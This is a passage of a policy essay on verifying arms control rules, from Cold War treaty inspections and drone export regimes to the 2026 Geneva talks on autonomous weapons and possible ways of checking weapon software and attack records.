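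The treaty called these vehicles "look-alikes". A look-alike had the same chassis as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembled it from outside, but it had no gun of 20 mm or more and was built so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Armoured ambulances were exempt and did not count even as look-alikes.

Some look-alikes, which resembled limited vehicles but did not count towards the limit, were armed. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists look-alikes by name, including versions of the American M113 that carried anti-tank missiles. An ordinary M113 with a machine gun and seats for a squad counted towards the limit, but one with missiles and no room for a squad did not. The negotiators chose seating as the test because an inspector could check it.

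Each country first declared its vehicles by giving the others technical data and photographs of every type from the side, front and top, with a scale marked in half-metres. For look-alikes, it also had to supply an interior photograph showing what distinguished the vehicle from a troop carrier. Countries had to report each new model when it entered service.

The protocol specifies how to convert one vehicle, the Soviet-designed MT-LB. Mechanics had to remove the seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. An army could reverse this only by cutting out the racks and refitting the seats in each vehicle.

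Inspectors then compared the vehicles with the declarations. Under the *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), they could require soldiers to open a look-alike's doors and hatches so they could look in from outside, though the host could cover sensitive equipment with a cloth. Teams of up to nine people could bring cameras and tape measures. The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. In each year of the three-year reduction period, a country had to accept inspections of up to 10 per cent of its declared units and facilities, and later up to 15 per cent a year.

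The treaty treated combat aircraft more strictly. Once a type counted as a combat aircraft, its reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions counted too, even if they carried no weapons. Inspectors therefore did not have to check whether a particular jet carried cameras or bombs. The main exception was for certain training aircraft that a country had disarmed and certified as unarmed, and inspectors could look inside those. The definition of combat aircraft does not mention a pilot. If the treaty's members had listed the Predator after 2001, unarmed Predators would have counted too.

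### Bombers and submarines that gave up nuclear weapons

START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Under both treaties, the countries checked compliance using satellites, a shared database, notifications and inspections. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's system as cheaper and simpler. New START allowed each country 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. A country could remove a bomber or a submarine's missile tube from the total without scrapping it by making it unable to use nuclear weapons.

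The US Air Force modified the B-1B bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for external cruise missiles and removed the cable connectors that nuclear weapons needed in the bomb bays. An inspector could see the weld, and the Air Force would have had to cut it out to fit the missiles again.

The later conversions were easier to reverse. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines. The fullest public account is on arms control researcher Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). As he understood it, the Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile from its tube and bolted the tube covers shut. The bomber conversions depended largely on a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft.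 The equipment also mattered, but inspectors would have found its absence harder to verify.

In February 2018 Russia declared that it could not confirm that the altered submarine tubes and bombers were unable to use nuclear weapons. It objected that the United States could put the missing parts back. Russia had inspected the altered tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*.

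The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible. Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Russia relied on a clause saying that the other side must be able to "confirm the results of the conversion". If a procedure was ambiguous, the country carrying it out had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not require that the other country be convinced.

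Podvig initially thought Russia probably had a point and the United States should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. He softened this view after rereading the treaty's protocol, which lets a country choose among several procedures. One makes the tube too small for any of the country's submarine missiles, and another removes parts needed for launch. The American method seems to have been permitted, but it gave Russia less assurance than a smaller tube would have. Podvig adds that Russia was partly responsible for the loose rules, because it had complained about the cost of conversions under START.

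Both governments knew roughly what the Navy had done to the tubes, so their dispute was about whether it was enough, not about undetected cheating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, which relied on self-reporting, satellites and mostly simple on-site measurements. That record would not include violations nobody discovered, but it is better than the record of the weaker systems Baker examined.

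Continued inspection was a reasonable answer to the risk that conversions could be reversed, until inspections under New START halted during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The State Department (2025) complained that without Russian notifications it had lost a principal source of information on Russia's conversions. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

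The United States could then make the B-52s nuclear again if it chose, as Russia had feared. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that Congress had already authorised the Air Force to reconvert them by the end of 2029. The Air Force estimated that reconverting about 30 aircraft would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each. A former B-52 pilot quoted in the article called the partial conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". The United States had an interest in keeping the conversion easy to reverse, just as an army that buys trucks for several payloads has an interest in being able to arm them later.

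### Two export regimes

Governments also classify uncrewed aircraft when they sell them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, dates from 1987 and aims to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest group, Category I, includes complete uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, whether or not they are armed, so it covers reconnaissance and target drones. Members should apply a "strong presumption" of refusing to export anything in this category.

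The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms takes the opposite approach and classifies aircraft by what they are for. Countries report their arms imports and exports each year in seven categories. The current wording, given in *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), covers uncrewed aeroplanes "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets". The entry for uncrewed helicopters also requires an integrated system for aiming and fire control.

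The Register did not always name drones. In 2006 a UN expert group concluded that the combat aircraft category covered uncrewed versions of combat aircraft but not purpose-built drones, according to the Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty*. In 2016 another group recommended that the category name uncrewed combat aircraft.

The table applies the original thresholds of the missile regime and the current wording of the Register to four machines.

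| Machine | Category I of the missile regime? | Listed in the UN Register? |
|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance aircraft | Yes | No |
| Reaper equipped with missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Small fixed-wing drone with light missiles and a range of 100 km | No | Yes |
| Ground robot with a machine gun | No | Not by name |

The missile regime's test is harder to evade because arming a Global Hawk does not change the aircraft's category. But the test also restricts aircraft that carry only cameras. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones that meet its thresholds without posing the nuclear danger it was meant to limit.

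The United States has twice loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In 2020 it decided to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted Category II. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that on 15 September 2025 the State Department announced it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. Reuters (2025) reported that this made it possible to sell Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The regime's thresholds did not change, but the United States decided alone that they should no longer lead to a presumption of refusal for these aircraft.

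The Register's wording fits the idea of an armed platform better, but it depends on what the parties admit about a design. A seller could have described an early Predator as a reconnaissance aircraft despite the hardpoints on its wings. If the buyer added missiles a year later, there would be no new transfer to report. The Register also has no inspectors to check governments' reports.

### A weapon that bolts on

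The earlier treaties had four main advantages in telling armed vehicles from unarmed ones: externally visible features, declared numbers, conversions that took time, and on-site access. All four are weaker to some degree for a ground robot with a gun turret.

SALT II relied on features that stayed on an aircraft from one satellite pass to the next. A turret is visible while it is attached, but soldiers can remove it before a satellite passes. Weapons carried in the internal bays of uncrewed combat aircraft or the closed payload sections of submarines are hidden from view.

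Counting remains useful for large machines. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023) judged that the United States and Russia could count each other's launchers and bombers fairly confidently by satellite, but would become less sure about warheads without notifications and inspections. Driverless launchers would pose a similar problem, because it is easier to count trucks in a yard by satellite than to identify what is in their containers. Small robots are difficult even to count, because a shed can hide several.

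A greater difficulty is that a unit could disarm its robots before inspectors arrived. A CFE inspection team gave at least 36 hours' notice before it reached the country. It named the first site between one and 16 hours after arrival, and the host then had up to nine hours to get the team there. In that time, a unit with armed robots could unbolt every turret and put the turrets in boxes less than two metres wide, which the CFE rules allowed the host to refuse to open. The host would have to declare any tank or artillery piece in such a box, but not a separate machine-gun turret.

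Surprise inspections would help, but a stricter definition would help more. A rule could count a truck as armed if it can be fitted with a missile, whether or not it has one, much as the CFE Treaty classified vehicles by whether they could carry a squad. An unarmed truck would then have no connections for launch commands, and perhaps a welded plate where a launcher would attach. An inspector could check both by opening a panel, and a workshop would need some time to reverse them.

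Inspecting vehicles for permanent weapon fittings could work for missile trucks and aircraft, which need wiring, strong mounts and fire-control equipment. It would work badly for a supply robot in Ukraine, because a machine gun held on by brackets may leave no permanent fitting.

Negotiators could instead count every vehicle of a type as armed once one of them has carried a weapon, as SALT II did for pilotless vehicles. Inspectors would then need to find only one armed example, and removing the turrets from the others would not change how they were counted. But the same limit would also apply to thousands of robots that carry food and wounded soldiers, which a separate rule for unarmed vehicles was supposed to prevent.

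### A difference in software

These agreements limited machines and did not regulate who or what chooses a target, so they provide no tested way to distinguish a launcher that waits for an operator from one that selects targets itself.

The B-52 conversion is the closest precedent, because the remaining difference between the converted and nuclear-armed versions lay partly in equipment and connections inside the aircraft. Inspectors could examine the converted bombers, yet Russia said it could not confirm the result. A software setting would be harder still to verify. Changing it need not alter the vehicle's shape or the number of vehicles, and an army could change it across a fleet before inspectors arrived. Inspectors could see the vehicle's computer, but they would need permission and methods to examine what it runs.

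Declared numbers would still have some value if the rule counted every vehicle whose hardware could support autonomous targeting. But such a count could include most self-driving vehicles, because the camera and computer that let a robot avoid a ditch may also be enough to recognise a tank.

SALT II's type rule could reduce that number by counting a type only after somebody had tested it with targeting software. During the Cold War, each superpower could follow the other's missile tests from a distance, because a missile's flight revealed much about what it could do, but a test of targeting software reveals much less. When Turkey's Kizilelma drone hit a target with a missile in 2025, an observer could have seen the strike without learning whether a person had ordered the shot.

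## The Geneva talks and the means of checking a rule on autonomy

No arms treaty yet deals with software that chooses targets, but governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts, which diplomats call the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), agreed on a description of these weapons. In November the member states gave the group two more years to develop an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. To be more than a promise, the agreement will also need a way to check what an army's software does.

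### What the September text counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. They adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the report a non-binding text that could lead to treaty negotiations.

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons concerned. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that could find, choose and attack a target without a person taking part in those steps. Hours before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern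 the whole description, so the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them.

The US directive, by contrast, classifies a weapon by what its owners intend. Anduril's Altius drone can therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive, but by in den Bosch's reading, its reported ability to choose targets would make it an autonomous weapon, whatever its owner's rules. The table applies the December wording and his explanation to the kinds of machines the Pentagon and other forces are buying.

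| Machine | Within the Geneva description? | Under the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck carrying supplies | No, because it has no weapon | Excluded |
| Unarmed drone that sends video to analysts | No | Excluded |
| The same drone sending coordinates to a launcher that fires without approval | Probably, as a component of a combined weapon | The launcher is covered, the drone's status is doubtful |
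| Driverless launcher that can fire only when a gunner orders it to | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that can choose targets but waits for approval because its owner requires it | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun on a driverless truck that shoots down drones by itself | Yes | Autonomous, but often exempt from senior review |

An unarmed vehicle on its own is outside the description, however well it drives itself. But because the description covers a "combination", it could include a sensor or a program on another machine, such as Maven, if either could send targets straight to a launcher. Having an officer approve each target would keep the sensor or program outside the description only if the software could not bypass the officer.

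In September 2025 the draft defined "lethal" as the capacity to kill a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Using a weapon only to destroy objects did not exclude it, so a gun that had only ever shot down drones would still have counted as lethal.

In den Bosch's explanation does not settle whether a launcher is already "capable" if it has the cameras and computer to choose targets but would need a software update to do so. If it is, a great many driverless launchers are autonomous weapons. Otherwise, an army could comply with the rule by keeping the update on a server until war broke out.

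Delegates also argued about how precisely people must choose targets. The description leaves out weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets". Pakistan objected that an army could define a group by its appearance and let the machine find the members. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a Korean campaigner's account of the session, gives the example of people in khaki shirts carrying backpacks and something long, which would also fit farmers with tools. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for "group of specific targets" instead, but the final text kept the original word order.

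In den Bosch's statement partly addressed Pakistan's concern. He said that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation, and that a category from which the system picks its own targets does not qualify. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. But a statement for the record is weaker than a clause in the text, and neither his statement nor the directive settles what a swarm may attack after the formation has scattered.

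Self-driving was only a minor topic in the debate. Turkey stated for the record that paragraph 36 does not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself autonomously within limits that a person has authorised. Few governments are likely to object to autonomous navigation. Self-protection is more contentious, because an army could interpret it as broadly as the US exemption for guns that defend driverless trucks.

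The UN discusses military AI outside weapons separately from the Geneva talks. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed, and asked governments for their views. That discussion can cover intelligence, planning and logistics software that the Geneva description leaves out. However, the same program may then fall under the General Assembly discussion when it recommends targets to an officer and under the Geneva talks when it is connected to a launcher.

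### What the experts cut

An earlier draft contained a paragraph against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. The transcript of 3 September, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why in den Bosch removed it. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also lost its references to design and development.

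These cuts affect what an inspector could look for. Finding a weapon in a depot proves a violation if the rule bans possession. Under a rule that restricts only use, an army may keep a launcher that chooses its own targets as long as it uses it lawfully. Evidence of a violation would then have to come from attacks, which outsiders cannot schedule and seldom see.

The July draft had also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A weapon is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did and why. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped all four requirements, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Failing to keep a usable record of an attack therefore breaks no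 rule in the final text.

The experts also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt warned that the new order could let an army comply by fitting a safety device, OhmyNews reports. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred the new order. Ireland and Norway then had a sentence added under which people must decide which measures the law requires and carry them out, "regardless of how control is exercised". That sentence probably matters more than the word order, because it means a safety device cannot replace a human decision.

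The ICRC had asked for two further limits. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These objects stay military, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Limits on types of target could also be easier to check than a general duty of judgment, because an inspector who was allowed to read a weapon's target library would at least know what should not be in it.

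### The November review conference

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's Seventh Review Conference open formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any one of them could block the proposal because the convention works by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The final session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

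The conference gave the expert group a mandate to continue in 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and should recommend its legal form in 2028. Some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible.

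Support for a treaty had grown during the autumn. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. A News reports that by the end of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That number may be so much higher because an instrument need not be binding.

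Russia set out its objections at the preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing law already applies in full, that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. Turkey also opposed a binding agreement. China took a vaguer position and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria responded to such views by arguing that differing national interpretations would undermine the law and that another round of discussion would not resolve the disagreements.

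Russia is right that an army may not attack civilians with any weapon, autonomous or not. But if each state decides what human control requires, states have no agreed standard for judging one another. Outsiders can learn little even about the United States, which has a written policy, because the Pentagon does not publish its senior reviews.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that in den Bosch mentioned the risk of a breakaway treaty in March. Such a treaty would escape the veto but would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include several of the largest producers.

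### Inspecting vehicles, watching tests and reading code

In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements covers human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not inspections. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. A later agreement could still include several kinds of checks.

Inspectors examining the vehicles could find launchers, mounts and wiring, as inspectors did under earlier arms treaties. They may learn more about autonomy from the radio. If a munition cannot receive a signal, like the later Russian V2U drones, an operator cannot approve its attack after launch. A launcher with a good radio is harder to classify, because its software might or might not require an order. Opening the electronics would also show the other side which frequencies and sensors the vehicle uses, and so how to jam or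 deceive it. The host could cover sensitive parts, but those may be the ones inspectors most need to see.

Inspectors can test how the software behaves. The host might drive a launcher onto a range, place a dummy tank in front of it and let them cut the radio link. If the launcher fires, it can attack without an order. If it holds fire, the inspectors learn only how it behaves under those conditions, because a hidden mode might need a password, a date or a particular location before it starts choosing targets.

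Civilian regulators have met this problem. In 2015 the US authorities announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Inspectors could hardly do the same for a missile launcher, because they would have to observe it in battle. The tests would also reveal from how far away the software recognises a tank and which decoys fool it, so a host would want to make them as undemanding as possible.

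Reading the code could expose a hidden mode that no test had triggered. Inspectors would look for every path by which the program can send a launch command and check whether each one requires an operator's order. This is feasible for a small program, such as one on a separate computer that controls only weapon release. It is much harder for a large program that uses machine learning. The part that recognises targets consists largely of millions of numbers set during training, and an inspector cannot tell from reading them how it will respond to a tractor.

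Source code is also among the most sensitive things an army could show. It might reveal which targets the weapon looks for, how it resists jamming and what errors an enemy could exploit. A state could reduce the risk by letting inspectors read the code in a guarded room on its own computers. It could then give them a hash of the approved program, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from it. On later visits, inspectors could compare hashes to check that a vehicle was still running the approved program, without reading the code again.

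The vehicle's computer could be altered, however, to run one program and report the hash of another. Inspectors would prefer to read the computer's memory with their own equipment, but the host would worry that this equipment might copy secrets or leave malicious software behind. If the host supplied the equipment instead, the inspectors would have reason to distrust it, because it too could be altered to give false results.

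### Ten altered launchers among 200

Suppose an army has 200 driverless launchers and declares that none can fire without a gunner's order. It has secretly altered ten so that they can. Inspectors choose 20 of the 200 at random.

Suppose an army has altered 10 of its 200 launchers and inspectors examine 20 chosen at random. If an alteration is always visible, they catch the army whenever the sample includes an altered launcher. The chance that the first launcher is unaltered is 190 in 200, the chance that the next is also unaltered is 189 in 199, and so on. Multiplying the 20 chances together gives about 0.34, so the inspectors find at least one altered launcher with a probability of about 0.66. If the alteration is in software and each examination of an altered launcher detects it only one time in ten, that probability falls to about 0.1, because a sample of 20 contains only one altered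 launcher on average.

| Launchers examined | Chance that an examination detects an alteration | Probability of finding at least one altered launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Certain | 0.66 |
| 40 | Certain | 0.90 |
| 20 | One in ten | 0.10 |
| 200 | One in ten | 0.65 |

Inspectors using the weak test would have to examine the entire fleet to do about as well as they could by examining 20 launchers with a reliable test. Better tests would therefore help more than larger inspection teams.

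Even the figure of 0.65 may be too high. It is based on the assumption that each examination is an independent chance of detection, as it would be if inspectors sometimes overlooked a badly hidden cable. But ten copies of one altered program are identical, so inspectors whose method cannot reveal the alteration in one launcher will probably miss it in the other nine. Examining all 200 launchers may therefore leave the probability of detection near 0.1.

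The army can also change the software back. With a day's notice, it can load the approved program onto the ten launchers before the inspection and reload the altered version afterward, so even a perfect examination would find nothing. Shorter notice would help, and so would a sealed recorder that logged every installation. But armies often update software for innocent reasons, so the log would fill with changes that inspectors would have to examine one by one. The recorder would not help against an army that kept its launchers within the rules in peacetime and sent them the altered version on the first day of a war.

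### Keeping a record of each attack order

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who have argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, proposes a way to check whether a person chose the target of an attack. An armed force would record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and give a hash of the record to the treaty's organisation. If another state later claimed that a machine had chosen the target, the force would have to produce the record, and the organisation would compute the hash again. If the two hashes matched, nobody had changed the record since the force submitted the first hash.

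For a driverless launcher that fires at a ship, the record might contain the radar track, the time, the operator's identity and the order to attack that ship. The hash reveals none of this, but a challenge would reveal much about the army's sensors and methods. To limit that disclosure, the organisation could let a few cleared examiners see the record and publish only their conclusion. The number of hashes might also show how busy the army was, unless the army combined each day's records into a single deposit.

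Such records could expose several kinds of violation that a vehicle inspection would miss. An army that had fired 60 missiles but could produce only 50 records would have to explain the other ten attacks. If one operator had approved 300 targets in ten minutes, the records would show that each approval took two seconds on average.

The hash proves only that a record has not changed, and the record may have been false from the start. A program that gives the orders in an operator's name would produce a complete set of valid records. Video of the operator would make the records harder to fake, but it would not show whether the person had thought about the target. The longer an army can wait before depositing the hash, the more time it has to invent a record, but a submerged vehicle or a jammed launcher cannot send a hash promptly.

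Recorders can also fail by accident, and the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 reportedly had none that worked. If a treaty excused missing records whenever a recorder broke, violators would break them on purpose, but treating every missing record as a violation would mean accusing armies that had only lost equipment in combat. A treaty should probably allow occasional gaps and require an investigation when an army's gaps are frequent or clustered around disputed attacks.

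Unlike code inspection, the proposal addresses the weapon's use, which is what the September text mainly restricts. It also keeps the software private. But somebody has to know that an attack took place before they can ask for its record.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack shows how little evidence an investigator may have without such a record. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on fighting in Libya the year before. Forces allied with the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli had pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons involved. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator.

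The panel did not clearly establish that a machine had hunted people on its own, although many news reports took its account to mean that this had happened for the first time. The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had selected and killed without an operator's involvement. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack by itself, and its chief executive said in 2021 that an operator has to press a button first. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, but its earlier advertising, which promoted autonomous operation and machine learning, is also poor evidence of what happened in Libya.

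At least three sequences of events could have led to the same explosion. An operator might have watched the video throughout and steered the drone into a truck. An operator might have marked the truck and then lost the link, leaving the software to finish the attack. Or somebody might have programmed the drone to fly to an area and attack whatever matched a stored profile. The machine would have selected the target only in the third case.

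Wreckage can identify a drone's model and perhaps its batch. It might include a camera, a processor and a radio, but these parts are consistent with all three sequences. The later V2U wrecks, which had no modem, were more informative. A bystander's video of a Kargu-2 diving at a truck would show where the drone went but not who chose the truck. The drone's memory might contain the answer, but it is aboard when the drone explodes. The control station might have a copy, but the station belongs to the side under suspicion.

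An intact drone would be better evidence of what the model can do. Under in den Bosch's reading, that evidence could be enough to classify the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator had directed every attack in Libya. A capability test therefore makes classification easier to investigate, but a rule about when an army may use the capability would still leave investigators with the same three sequences.

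### Rules that worked without full verification

Many supporters of a treaty answer that governments have often accepted rules they could not fully check. In 1995 the members of the Geneva convention banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol has no inspectors, yet such weapons have not become a normal part of war. Most armies had not invested much in them before the ban and could usually achieve the same military result by other means. Widespread use would also have been hard to hide, because many soldiers would have had the same unusual injury.

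The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has no routine inspections and relies mainly on its members' own reports. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European members have recently withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. They left openly, so this was not a failure to detect cheating. Their withdrawal shows that a government may abandon even a rule it has kept when it expects to need the weapon against an enemy who is not bound by the rule.

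The main warning comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. After joining it, the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Other governments suspected this for years but could not prove it. The treaty did not stop a determined and powerful member, though it may still have discouraged other countries.

Autonomous targeting would be easy for a state to hide, like biological weapons, and many armies expect it to be useful, like mines. Neither comparison suggests that an unverified ban would hold between enemies at war. An army that believed its opponent had removed the operator from each attack would have a strong incentive to do the same, even if that belief was wrong.

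The case for a rule is stronger in peacetime and among armies that already submit weapons to legal review. Manufacturers could no longer openly advertise a prohibited mode to those armies. Government lawyers could cite the rule when refusing to approve a weapon, and engineers who knew of a violation would have a clear reason to report it. These effects would vary between countries because they depend on people inside the country being able to object. The United States and Israel could complain that a treaty constrained their armies, which face critical lawyers and a free press, more than Russia's.

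That complaint is a reason not to claim more for a treaty than anyone can check. A government could accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for example, if it could defend itself without them even when an enemy cheated. Giving up automatic missile defence in return for an enemy's unverified promise would be much riskier. The ICRC's proposals nearly make this distinction, since they would forbid autonomous weapons that target people but still allow autonomous attacks on incoming missiles.
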